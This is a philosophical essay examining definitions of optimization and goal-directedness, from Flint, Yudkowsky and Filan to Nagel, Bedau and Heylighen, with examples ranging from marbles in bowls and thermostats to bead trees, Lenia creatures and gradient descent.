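Flint's conclusion that a billiard table is not an optimizing system depends on what he takes the target to be. He observes that if someone moves one ball while the others are still moving, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, and he infers that there is no target set they reach despite the disturbance. But friction stops the balls whether or not someone moves one, so they still reach the set of states in which every ball is at rest. That set is a tiny part of the basin, because it requires every velocity to be zero, though it leaves the positions free. With that set as the target,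 the billiard table meets the definition of an optimizing system.

Flint can't exclude the billiard balls by requiring the target to be a particular arrangement, because he doesn't require this of the tree. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape, but he counts every fully grown tree as part of the target. Nothing in the definition explains why branches may end up in different places and billiard balls may not.

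A reader suggested a different target for the billiard table: all the balls in pockets. Without friction, and with perfectly elastic collisions, nearly every ball would eventually drop into a pocket, so the system tends towards that target. On this description, friction is a perturbation that stops some balls before they reach a pocket. Whether the table is optimizing then depends on whether friction counts as part of the system.

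The satellite raises a similar problem, because Flint contradicts himself about it. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. Later, when comparing his terms with those of dynamical systems theory, he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, which he describes as a system that stably loops through its target set. His first verdict is correct for an ideal satellite with no drag. A limit cycle attracts nearby states, as the steady swing of a pendulum clock does, but an ideal orbit has other closed orbits next to it, and a pushed satellite moves to one of those.

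A real satellite in a low orbit loses speed to the atmosphere and eventually falls. The same reader noted that this makes it an optimizing system whose target is wreckage on the ground. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its course, it is an optimizing system whose target is the orbit, and drag is a perturbation rather than part of the mechanism.

Flint could restrict the definition to target sets that form a natural class. Another reader thought that people already rely mostly on a judgement of what counts as natural when they decide whether a system optimizes, and that this judgement depends on what the observer has seen before. The restriction probably wouldn't help with billiards anyway, since "all balls at rest" is a very natural physical description.

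A third reader proposed replacing target sets with a ranking of states, because some aims, such as traveling as fast as possible, have no end state. Flint replied that every system would then qualify, since one can always invent a ranking that the system climbs. Shah raised the same problem about utility functions. Flint considered allowing only rankings with a compact description, but called this "quite dicey". The reader doubted that every system would qualify and gave the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe, which goes nowhere before or after a push. Flint agreed that this rock does not optimize, and suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the sizes of the target set and the basin. These are equal for the rock, so its degree is zero.

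### Choosing the configuration space

Comparing the sizes of the basin and the target set requires deciding what to count. One reader imagined adding dummy variables to the description of a system, with a rule that resets them all to zero at each step. Twenty dummy variables that can each be 0 or 1 make the basin about a million times larger and leave the target set the same size. Adding such variables can make any system look like a powerful optimizer. The reader thought Occam's razor might be a way to choose the right configuration space, but expected observers to keep disagreeing about which description is simplest.

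Flint's essay contains a partial defence, because he insists on analysing physical systems, and adding symbols to a description of a valley adds no atoms to the valley. But it doesn't cover the reader's second example, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If the variable has 64 bits, the program takes about 18 billion billion possible values to a single one. These bits are physically real, and resetting them is still trivial.

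Another reader asked about a metal bar. Heat flows from the hot parts to the cold parts until the temperature is uniform. This happens from any starting pattern that does not vaporize the bar, and it happens again if someone warms one end. The bar is an optimizing system if we describe it by its temperature at each point, but not if we describe it by the motions of all its atoms. For an isolated bar with a fixed energy, almost every arrangement of atomic motions corresponds to a nearly uniform temperature, so the target set fills almost the whole basin.

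Flint counts atomic arrangements for the universe. An arrangement chosen at random would almost certainly be a near-uniform gas, so the states of maximum entropy make up nearly the entire basin, and by this count the universe optimizes extremely weakly or not at all. The reader who gave the metal bar example replied that we could count large-scale descriptions instead. "A thin gas of uniform temperature" is only one of very many such descriptions, so by that count the universe is an extremely powerful optimizer that takes almost forever to finish. If Flint counts atomic arrangements for the universe, he should also count them for the ball.

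Another reader argued that this creates a problem for all his examples. Entropy in a closed system tends to increase, so there are more possible atomic arrangements at the end than at the start. When a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil and spores, a smaller set of arrangements becomes a larger one, which is the reverse of what the definition requires. The same is true of the ball, because friction brings it to rest by warming the valley, which scatters energy among the molecules of the ground. The target set is small only if we describe the ball's position and velocity and leave out the heat.

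Flint discusses entropy in the essay, but to address a different problem. Every sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, so no system stays in its target set forever. He suggests assuming an external power source, or requiring the tendency to last only until some time T. Neither change determines which variables to count. An engineer would naturally choose position and velocity for a ball, which seems harmless, but the choice is still the engineer's, and under it the ball counts as an optimizer.

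### The perturbation clause

The requirement that a system keep its tendency "despite perturbations" may not rule out the simplest cases, although it appears to. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review posted beneath *The ground of optimization*, argues that it is redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside its basin, the system still goes to the target set, by the definition of a basin. If the disturbance pushes the system out, the definition doesn't require it to reach the target set.

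Flint includes the whole physical system in the configuration, so the ball's shape is part of the state. Disturbances that seem to change the rules by which the ball moves, such as turning it into a cube, are therefore changes of state, and the cube lies outside the basin. Robustness is then a measure of how far the basin extends and in which directions.

Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor with a sizeable basin. Flint himself says his concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with one or more attractors. For systems that settle at an equilibrium under an unchanging law, the converse theorems imply that the same systems pass the tests "it descends something" and "it returns from a broad basin", so replacing the first test with the second does not exclude any more of them.

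Flint accepts this consequence for physical attractors. A reader asked whether putting a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy creates a system that optimizes for an even larger black hole. Flint answered that it does, and compared it to a ball rolling down a hill. He added that the black hole does not respond meaningfully to obstacles, so his definition is not yet a good account of agency. Kosoy argues that if optimization were the property that makes AI dangerous, runaway global warming would belong in the same category as dangerous AI, since it "optimizes" for higher temperatures. She would reserve agency for systems that also learn.

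### Improbability in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from the improbability of the outcome. It assumes that we know the preferences of the process, in the form of an ordering of outcomes from worse to better, and that we can count outcomes or assign them probabilities. Where outcomes are equally likely,

optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one).

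An outcome in the best millionth of the possibilities scores about 20 bits, and one in the best trillionth scores about 40. The ordering also deals with the entropy problem. Yudkowsky's example is a switch that decides whether the world survives. Forcing the switch into the right position releases at least one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. Entropy falls among the variables that matter to someone and rises among the rest.

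No one has supplied an ordering for a rock. Suppose we rank positions by height, with lower positions better, and divide the valley into 1,000 equal patches. A rock in the lowest patch scores log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If we divide the valley into a million patches, it scores about 20. If we rank positions by their distance from some tree on the ridge, it may score almost nothing. So we can give the rock as much optimization power as we like by changing the ranking and the size of the patches.

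The post also reads the formula as measuring how surprising the outcome would be if no optimization process were present. If the probabilities already include gravity and friction, a rock at the bottom is unsurprising and scores 0 bits. This excludes the rock, but by the same reasoning, a person who understood a robot's machinery well enough would not be surprised by the robot's success either. One commenter extended this reasoning to checkers, arguing that a computer can now play provably correct checkers as deterministically as water runs downhill, so playing checkers would seem to require no optimization power. Another commenter objected that solving a problem may have required optimization even if the solution is now known.

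Yudkowsky adds two conditions that deal with the rock more directly. Describing a process by its preferences and its power should shorten our total description of events, and there should be no better description that leaves out optimization. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to add that it wants to, because "the coin always lands heads" is already a complete description. He expects optimization to be the better description when we can disturb a system so much that we cannot predict its intermediate steps, but can still predict a narrow final outcome.

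A rock bouncing down a rough slope comes close to meeting that description. We can't predict each bounce, but we can predict that it will end up in the hollow. The rock fails to meet the description because "loose rocks roll downhill" is as good an explanation as the one for the coin. Excluding the rock is reasonable, but it depends on which descriptions are available to us. Yudkowsky calls the condition epistemic, and he grants that a sufficiently powerful mind might model a human brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention the human's preferences.

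Commenters pointed out other ways that bits fail to measure optimization. Climbing the only hill in a landscape gets the same score as finding the highest of many hills, if the landscapes are the same size and the final points are equally rare. Yet the second task is much harder, and a rock cannot do the equivalent, which is to find the lowest of many hollows, because it stops in the first one deep enough to hold it. A high score is also not always evidence of an optimizer. If we knew that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits would be evidence against one, even though an outcome that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

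### Bottle caps and livers

Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) criticizes definitions of optimization based on outcomes. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or did something random. Filan includes Yudkowsky's measure among them. A rock in a valley counts as an optimizer if the quantity is how low the rock lies, because a rock that moved at random would usually end up higher.

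Filan's first counterexample, which came from Abram Demski, is the bottle cap that Hubinger and colleagues later used. It passes the test because water would escape far more easily without it. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky's definition avoids this counterexample, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap. This makes him uneasy, because he thinks a system that pursues its objective badly, in ways that are easy to predict from its source code, should still count as an optimizer.

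Filan's second counterexample is his own liver, which is too complicated to describe briefly. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine what the liver could do to raise his bank balance much further. But it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. Flint responded that he considers only the whole system of the person and the economy, which does tend towards a higher balance, and he rejected the question of which organ is responsible. Filan replied that the liver clearly does optimize something, since it keeps parts of the body's chemistry stable, but that he was asking only whether it optimizes his income.

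Flint's treatment of the bottle cap is more convincing, though it needs repair. He says the basin and the target set are both the set of states with the water inside the bottle, so the cap does not optimize for keeping water in. A reader objected that he had chosen the basin to get this result, and imagined a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the stray vapour would eventually end up in the bottle, so the true basin would be much larger than the target set. This is correct for the one-way cap, but with an ordinary cap, spilled water does not go back into the bottle, however one describes the states, so Flint's verdict stands. An ordinary cap does spring back when someone squeezes it slightly, so the definition allows that it optimizes for its own shape.

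Requiring a target set smaller than the basin can also exclude a system that seems goal-directed. One reader described a capable AI whose only aim is to keep a chess set in its present position, and which stops trying once anyone moves a piece. Its target set is its entire basin, so Flint's definition excludes it, as it does the bottle cap.

In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan argues that the family of definitions he attacks also leaves out some real optimizers. The name comes from thought experiments about responsibility in which a person acts freely but could not have done otherwise. A similar case is a room with two thermostats, where the second takes over if the first fails. The first controls the temperature, but removing it would not change the result.

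Filan concludes that a definition should refer to a system's internal workings, so that someone could tell whether an algorithm optimizes by examining it rather than running it. For example, he says he can tell that gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed) is an optimization algorithm because it improves its objective a little at each iteration. A definition based on this reason alone would include the rock again, because a physicist can tell without releasing the rock that it will get a little lower at each moment on a steady slope. To exclude the rock, the definition must identify some further difference between the algorithm's internals and the rock's. In a later review of his post, Filan wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had yet produced the kind of definition he wanted.

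### Perturbations inside the Game of Life

Some disputes about what to count disappear in a world simple enough to describe completely. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) defines Flint's robustness and retargetability for John Conway's Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Krakovna and Kumar expect their approach to carry over to most settings where an agent is part of the world it acts on.

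On the grid, the list of live cells is the whole state, so there is no need to choose between describing it by atoms or by temperatures. A disturbance is just another change to the grid, so we don't have to imagine an experimenter intervening from outside. A reader suggested measuring the size of a target set by counting grid patterns.

Simple patterns can still pass a recovery test. In the Game of Life, a square of four live cells with nothing else nearby persists because each cell has three live neighbours. If we kill one cell, the other three have two live neighbours each and survive, while the empty corner has three and comes back to life, so the square is restored after one step. If we kill two cells, the remaining two have one live neighbour each, and both die. The square thus recovers from some disturbances but not others, like the ball in its valley. Attributing a goal to it is about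 as plausible as attributing one to the ball.

### Accepting attractors as optimizers

*Defining optimization*, a page on the Dovetail researchers' wiki, acknowledges that most attempts to define optimization would count any path through a basin of attraction. It also notes that most people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive, and that very simple attractors are neither. The researchers "bite this bullet" and count attractors as optimizers, while treating agents as the more interesting class.

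Dovetail does not consider made-up targets, like that of Shah's twitching robot, a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to deal with them. A third case is ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out over the whole state space. Such a system cannot stay in a small target set forever, so Dovetail suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of part of a path. This fits Flint's time limit T and the ball, which stays at the bottom of its valley only until something larger moves the valley.

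Dovetail's position is consistent, and calling the rock an optimizer is no longer absurd if the word doesn't imply a goal. But then we can't infer that training has a goal from the fact that it is an optimizer. That inference would need some feature that separates agents from other attractors. A larger basin is an unpromising candidate, because one can widen a rock's basin by digging a wider valley.

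## Is robustness to disturbance enough?

Robustness to disturbance is not enough for having a goal, because a marble in a bowl is robust but has no goal. Even so, many philosophers and engineers have taken the mark of a goal to be persistence, which means compensating for disturbances so as to still reach the same outcome. They added further conditions to exclude the marble, but each of the main ones either still counts some equilibrium as goal-directed or excludes something that seems to have a goal.

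Persistence is an attractive test because an observer can check for it without knowing anything about minds. A missile that hits an aircraft once may have been lucky, but luck is a poor explanation if it still hits after the aircraft has swerved and the wind has blown the missile off course. The test also does not require the future to influence the past, since the missile responds to how far off course it is now. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* describes goals as states that control systems try to achieve and maintain despite obstacles or perturbations.

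### Ducasse's water tank

The philosopher C. J. Ducasse, in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), denied that maintaining an equilibrium is purposive. He was answering E. R. Guthrie, who had classed some self-restoring bodily equilibria as purposive. Ducasse's counterexample is a water tank with a ball float. Drawing water lowers the level, and the ball falls with it and opens the intake pipe. Water then flows in until the level is restored. The disturbance causes its own correction, but Ducasse calls the process purely mechanical. He thinks people call the restored level an "end", and not just an effect, because they want it restored.

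Ducasse also doubts that bodily equilibria are as dependable as they look. We can predict only that an animal will either keep the salts in its blood in proportion or sicken and die. He compares this to a hospital ward where every soldier's wounds had missed the vital organs. A pious man took this as evidence of God's mercy, but the soldiers with worse wounds had died. This is a good reason not to infer persistence from survivors alone, but the objection does not apply to systems that an experimenter can disturb at will, such as the tank or a training run.

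Ducasse reserves the word "purposive" for acts caused jointly by a belief and a desire. By this standard, a squirrel storing nuts has no purpose, because Ducasse assumes it has no beliefs about next winter. Nagel rejected such a standard as a general test for goals. Okasha (2022) reports in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Nagel wanted the test to cover organisms and machines that cannot have intentions.

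The tank is a problem even for people who set a lower standard. It corrects its water level with a float and a valve, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature with a sensor and a heater. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a research project description, lists thermostats among the systems that achieve goals. It is hard to see how someone could say that a thermostat achieves goals but the tank doesn't.

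### Control by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to say what self-correcting devices have in common. They call behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. Their more precise category, teleological behaviour, requires negative feedback, in which the object's error, the gap between its present state and the goal, controls what it does next and so keeps it from overshooting. They count a target-seeking torpedo as purposeful, but not a clock, because a clock's movement has no final condition even though someone designed it for a purpose.

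Feedback does not guarantee success. If a machine overreacts to its error, each correction can overshoot by more than the last, and the machine misses its goal. Rosenblueth and his co-authors compare this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. Gradient descent can fail in the same way. On the loss (θ − 3)², with step size η, the error θ − 3 changes at each step according to

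new error = (1 − 2η) × old error.

Each step shrinks the error by a fifth when η = 0.1, but reverses its sign and increases its size by a fifth when η = 1.1.

Gradient descent with a small step size is a clear case of negative feedback. But if negative feedback only requires a correction that depends on the error and opposes it, a marble near the bottom of a bowl also qualifies, because the force on it is roughly proportional to its displacement and points the other way.

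Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude the marble by also requiring purposeful behaviour to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy for its response. A torpedo runs on its own fuel, and signals from the target only steer it. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl rolls back on the energy of the push, so its behaviour is passive, like that of a thrown stone.

This condition may still admit some rocks. It allows an object to store energy from an earlier input, and a rock on a ledge arguably does so, since a light tap releases far more energy than it supplies. If the ledge is above a round hollow, the rock then settles at the bottom under a force that opposes its displacement. To exclude this rock, we would have to require that signals from the goal direct the behaviour, and explain why the slope beneath the rock is not such a signal.

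Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) analyzes goal-directedness without relying on feedback. When an aircraft under fire from an automatic gun changes course, the change affects both where the aircraft will be and where the gun points. Sommerhoff calls the gun's direction and the aircraft's position "directively correlated" with respect to a hit if, for every change of course within some range, they match in the way a hit requires. His analysis can also cover Rosenblueth and colleagues' example of a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly for any signal to correct the movement mid-strike.

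Sommerhoff also required the response and the circumstances to be independent apart from this matching. The gun could in principle point in any direction, regardless of where the aircraft was. Without this requirement, the marble would count as goal-directed, since every push that displaces it also produces a matching force.

### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel adopted the independence requirement from Sommerhoff because he had recognized a form of the triviality objection himself. Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), quotes him as saying that if every equilibrium counted, the label "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would be superfluous. The requirement is that, within certain limits, any value of one controlling variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Okasha finds it somewhat obscure, but examples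 make it clearer.

In a pendulum with a one-kilogram bob, the disturbance is the angle at which the bob hangs from the vertical, and the correction is the force that pulls it back along its arc. This force equals the bob's weight times the sine of the angle, which is about 1.7 newtons at 10 degrees. As long as nobody alters the pendulum, the laws of physics allow no other force at that angle. The angle and the force are not independent, so the pendulum does not have a goal.

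Nagel contrasts this with the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90% water. In his simplified account, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks, the kidneys remove water faster. But no law of physics determines how fast a kidney must work when the blood contains a given amount of water. The rate matches the need only because of how a healthy body is organized, and a diseased kidney may work too slowly.

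His other example is the Watt governor, which has two weighted arms that a steam engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms when the governor is disconnected, but the two vary together once it is connected. According to Nagel, a system has a goal if its organization connects the correction to the disturbance, but not if a law of nature alone connects them.

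Independence then depends on what counts as a law. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), Patrick Suppes explains that Nagel meant *known* laws and accepted that this makes independence relative to the state of science. Nagel also granted that if the connection between the governor and the engine's speed were a law of nature, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed. In 1961 he had pointed out that scientists reclassify systems as they learn more. Before Newton, for example, people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel's condition explains why physicists stopped attributing goals to falling stones, but it has the odd consequence that whether a system has a goal can depend on how much physics we know.

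### The equilibrium problem

Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that excludes systems like the pendulum. One could instead accept that all of them have goals. Bedau repeats Nagel's complaint against this view and adds that it would assign the wrong goal to a malfunctioning system. For example, a broken thermostat that steadily held a room at 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal. He then argues that several readings of Nagel's condition fail, as does a later proposal.

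Suppose Nagel requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system. This excludes an ideal pendulum but admits one whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with temperature. It also admits one that hangs from a balloon, since air pressure changes the balloon's altitude and so the strength of gravity. Bedau adds that most real pendulums pass this test, because factors like air resistance vary independently of gravity.

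If we require the independent variables to be restoring forces, as the kidneys and muscles are, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it still qualifies. Gravity and magnetism restore the bob independently, but adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal. If we also require the restoring forces to be coordinated, we exclude the magnetic pendulum, but we also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because they respond directly only to the water in the blood, not to each other.

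Nagel's remarks about the pendulum suggest that the disturbance must be independent of the correction. Bedau replies that this excludes too much, because in a working goal-directed system the corrections always balance the disturbances. Nagel therefore revised the condition to require that the two be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. He illustrates this version with the disconnected governor. Bedau's counterexample is a marble in a bowl. If someone slices off the bowl's sides, the marble no longer returns to the centre, so the match between its displacement and the force also depends on the system's structure.

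The counterexample needs some repair. On a flat surface, the restoring force is zero wherever the marble is, so it cannot vary at a given displacement, whereas the arms of a loose governor can take any spread at a given engine speed. But if the bowl is made of soft metal, someone can bend it to change the slope at a given distance from the centre, which can give the force there a wide range of values. The force depends on both gravity and the shape of the bowl, just as the governor's behaviour depends on both physics and the way it is connected. So Bedau is right that the revised condition admits the marble.

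Bedau last considers Robert Van Gulick's proposal that the causal connection between disturbance and correction in a goal-directed system must not be simple and direct. He responds with an imaginary pendulum whose steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. The whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another one in a gravity-free chamber. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature of the chamber depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connections are very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal.

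Bedau concludes that extra variables and complications can never produce a goal, and suggests that the pendulums lack one because their behavior does not benefit anyone or anything. The failure of six conditions does not prove that a seventh would fail, although he says he gives a general argument elsewhere. His examples do show that complexity alone is not enough for a goal, at least for readers who share his intuition that none of these pendulums has one.

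### Is gradient descent more independent than the marble?

The following test extends Nagel's and Bedau's arguments to gradient descent, which is not among their examples. With the loss (θ − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, each step is −0.2 times the error, θ − 3. At θ = 0, the error is −3 and the step is 0.6. While the program runs normally, no other step is possible at that error, just as no other force is possible on the pendulum at 10 degrees. If we treat the update rule like a law of nature, gradient descent fails Nagel's condition.

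Someone who thinks training has a goal could reply that the update rule is not a law of nature. The computer can store the estimate in one memory location and the step in another. A programmer could pause the program, leave θ at 0 and change the stored step to 5 or −200. Physics allows any combination of the two values, and only the program makes the step match the estimate. Gradient descent would then pass Nagel's test for the same reason the governor does.

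This is true, but it also applies to a computer simulation of a marble in a bowl, which can store the marble's position and the force on it in separate memory locations. If separate storage were enough for having a goal, the simulated marble would have one and the real marble would not, although the simulation only reproduces the real marble's motion.

Separate storage also depends on how the programmer chooses to write the rule. The same update can be written as

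new θ = 0.8θ + 0.6.

This produces the same estimates (0, 0.6, 1.08 and so on) without storing a step. It is implausible that one version of the program has a goal and the other does not.

The defender might instead reply that the programmer could have chosen another loss, which would produce a different step from the same θ. But bending the bowl would likewise change the force on the marble at the same displacement. Nagel's condition excludes both gradient descent and the marble if we hold the loss and the bowl fixed, and admits both if we let them change. It therefore gives no reason to attribute a goal to gradient descent but not to the marble.

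### Goals as far-from-equilibrium attractors

Another strategy is to consider energy again. Francis Heylighen, in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (2023), interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. A system is far from equilibrium if it needs a continuing flow of energy or matter to stay as it is. A candle flame meets this condition because it goes out without wax and oxygen, while a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl does not, since it stays there without any such flow.

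Heylighen argues that this interpretation explains the features that earlier writers associated with goals, including negative feedback and persistence, since a system recovers from any disturbance that leaves it in its basin of attraction. He also argues that sufficiently resilient attractors tend to form on their own in complex reaction networks. He considers the resulting self-maintaining organization an abstract model of the first goal-directed systems.

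Heylighen's reason for excluding the marble is less informative. According to Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, he argues that a marble returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness. The triviality objection starts from the same intuition, which does not explain why a flow of energy should make the difference.

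The energy condition also admits some doubtful cases. A pendulum clock draws energy from a falling weight and returns to its steady swing after a nudge, but Rosenblueth and his co-authors deny that its movement is purposeful. The vortex in a draining bathtub needs a continual flow of water, and Bedau uses it as an example of something with no interests of its own. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) proposes a stricter account. It requires a system with a goal to be far from equilibrium, to acquire reliable information about its environment in a way that depends on its history, and to use that information to keep itself viable.

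### Beads that seek energy

A more lifelike test of Heylighen's proposal comes from Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015), in *End-directed evolution and the emergence of energy-seeking behavior in a complex system*. They put 10 to 60 metal beads, each 4 millimetres across, in a dish of viscous oil and applied 15,000 to 30,000 volts between an electrode above the oil and a ring electrode in it. The beads gathered into strings, and when one string touched the ring, the beads formed a tree with swaying branches.

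The researchers tracked the rate of entropy production, which measures how fast the system dissipates energy:

entropy production = voltage × current ÷ temperature.

At 26,000 volts and 50 microamperes, for example, the system dissipates 1.3 watts, which at room temperature produces about 4.4 millijoules per kelvin of entropy each second. In repeated trials at about that voltage, the trees had very different shapes but reached nearly the same rate. The tree falls apart without the voltage, so it is a far-from-equilibrium system.

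The team disturbed the trees in several ways:

| Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| Two plastic gates kept the tree where entropy production was lower, and then one gate opened | The tree moved to where entropy production was higher |
| The researchers tilted the dish by about 5 degrees for 5 seconds, which moved the tree away | The tree returned to the region of higher entropy production |
| A coating raised the electrical resistance of part of the ring | The tree moved up to the coated part and then backed away |
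| The researchers cut off a segment with several branches | The beads reattached, sometimes in a new arrangement, and restored the earlier rate |

In another experiment, they arranged 20 beads into trees of different lengths. Ten two-bead trees produced entropy more slowly than longer trees, and a single 20-bead tree produced it fastest. When they tilted the dish repeatedly, for 10 seconds each time, the beads tended to regroup into longer trees. Pairs, for instance, regrouped into trees of four. This result is an average over ten runs for each starting arrangement.

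The tree is persistent and needs a flow of energy, so it seems to meet Heylighen's definition, but it is unclear what its goal would be. Kondepudi and colleagues say they could have described the behaviour by the current or the resistance instead of entropy production. At a fixed voltage and a nearly constant temperature, higher entropy production, higher current and lower resistance always occur together, so these experiments cannot show which of them would be the goal. Kondepudi and colleagues say only that the tree resembles organisms "in a rudimentary way". They also apply the term "end-directed" to closed systems that settle at a minimum of free energy, so the term does not exclude ordinary equilibria.

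The three researchers say that no potential is associated with rates of entropy production, whereas a marble minimizes its energy. Even so, if the beads and oil follow a fixed deterministic law on a compact set of states, Conley's theorem supplies a function that falls as they approach their attractor. The researchers also say that no theory explains why the current rises. In a simple resistor at constant voltage, the current and entropy production fall, because the resistor heats up and its resistance increases. So higher entropy production describes where the tree goes but does not yet explain why it goes there.

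### Lenia patterns without energy

Cool and colleagues question the energy condition from the other direction, by studying persistent patterns whose rules include no energy variable. Lenia is a continuous version of the kind of cell-by-cell system that the Game of Life belongs to. Each cell on a grid has a value between 0 and 1. At each step, a computer takes a weighted average of the cells around it and updates its value:

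new value = old value + Δt × G(weighted average).

Here Δt is the size of the time step and G is a fixed growth function whose value can be positive or negative. The computer sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Some starting patterns hold together and travel across the grid, and researchers call them creatures.

The team blocked regions of the grid, so that nearby cells averaged only over cells outside those regions. This can distort or destroy a creature that comes close. They tested four creatures in ten environments, starting each from the centre in 360 directions, for a total of 14,400 runs of 2,000 steps each. Three of the creatures tended to turn away from the blocked regions or travel along their edges, although nobody had designed a mechanism for avoidance. The fourth died when it met them.

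To find out how the turning works, the team placed a permanent three-by-three blocked patch at each active cell of a creature, one cell at a time. They compared the creature's cell values with 5,400 snapshots of it in undisturbed runs, and counted it as recovered if its distance from a typical snapshot, averaged over five consecutive steps, stayed within the normal range. Patches on the right side generally turned a creature left, and patches on the left turned it right. Large turns occurred only after long recoveries with a lot of distortion. The patch positions that caused them were next to positions where a patch killed the creature or left it unable to recover. In the creature that kept dying, patches along most of the front were lethal, so it had little chance to turn.

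A creature recovers its shape but not necessarily its direction, because the rules treat all directions alike and it is equally stable whichever way it travels. For three of the creatures, the resulting change in direction usually takes them away from the blocked region. Cool and colleagues point out that this "could have been otherwise".

A ball in a long, level gutter behaves somewhat similarly. If someone pushes it diagonally, it returns to the lowest line of the gutter but ends up farther along, away from the push. The Lenia creatures do more, because they begin to turn before the blocked region reaches any of their active cells. But recovering in one respect while moving away from the disturbance is not in itself a sign of a goal.

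The Lenia team objects that Heylighen's energy condition excludes their creatures, however richly they behave, because Lenia's rules have no energy variable. They suggest that the shape of a system's attractors and basins might be enough to measure its goal-directedness, but they have not constructed such a measure. Such a measure would place the ball in a bowl on the same scale as the creatures and living things, so dropping the energy condition readmits the case it was meant to exclude.

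Gradient descent is also hard to classify by energy. The rule "new θ = 0.8θ + 0.6" has no energy term, but any computer that runs it uses electricity. If the computer's power supply counts, gradient descent is far from equilibrium, but so is a simulation of a marble in a bowl. If only the rule counts, θ approaches 3 and needs no flow of energy to stay there, so Heylighen's restriction excludes gradient descent along with the marble.

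## Is reaching the same end by different means enough?

Reaching the same end by different means is not enough for having a goal if the means differ only in their starting point, since a ball reaches the bottom of a bowl from any side. A stricter condition requires a system to get around obstacles, even if it must first move away from its end. This excludes a ball stuck behind a barrier but includes oil droplets that get through a maze. Neither condition easily accounts for systems that never reach their end.

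### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stay pressed against the card instead of going round its edge to reach the magnet. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another route. James concluded that the filings' path is fixed, so they reach the end only if circumstances allow, whereas Romeo can vary his path indefinitely to reach a fixed end.

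He made the same point by comparing air bubbles with a frog under water. If someone holds an upturned jar above them, the bubbles get stuck beneath it. The frog explores, even swimming down, away from the air it needs, until it finds the rim.

Philosophers later called this feature plasticity, and R. B. Braithwaite made it the mark of goal-directed behaviour in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Lee and McShea summarize his criterion in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) as movement towards the goal under a variety of circumstances. Braithwaite called the range of circumstances in which a system reaches its goal the "variancy", so a system with a larger variancy is more plastic.

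*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) includes two meanings of this criterion in its definition of a plastic system, which is one that achieves an outcome "from different starting positions or via alternative causal paths". The ball in a bowl meets the first half of this definition, which requires little more than a basin of attraction. But the ball does not find a way around obstacles as Romeo does. A barrier across a slope stops it even if it could reach the bottom by first rolling back uphill and around the end of the barrier.

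### What counts as a detour

Whether a system moves away from its end depends on how we measure distance. Take a three-by-three maze with the start in the bottom left square and the exit in the bottom right. A wall fills the lower two squares of the middle column, so the only route goes up two squares, across two and down two.

An algorithm that Lee published in 1961 finds routes through mazes by numbering the squares. As *Physical maze solvers* (2016) explains, it starts at the destination, labels the neighbouring squares 1, labels their unlabelled neighbours 2, and continues until every accessible square has a number. To get out, one always moves to a neighbour with the lowest number. In the nine-square maze, this gives:

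| Moves made | Straight-line distance to exit | Lee's number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

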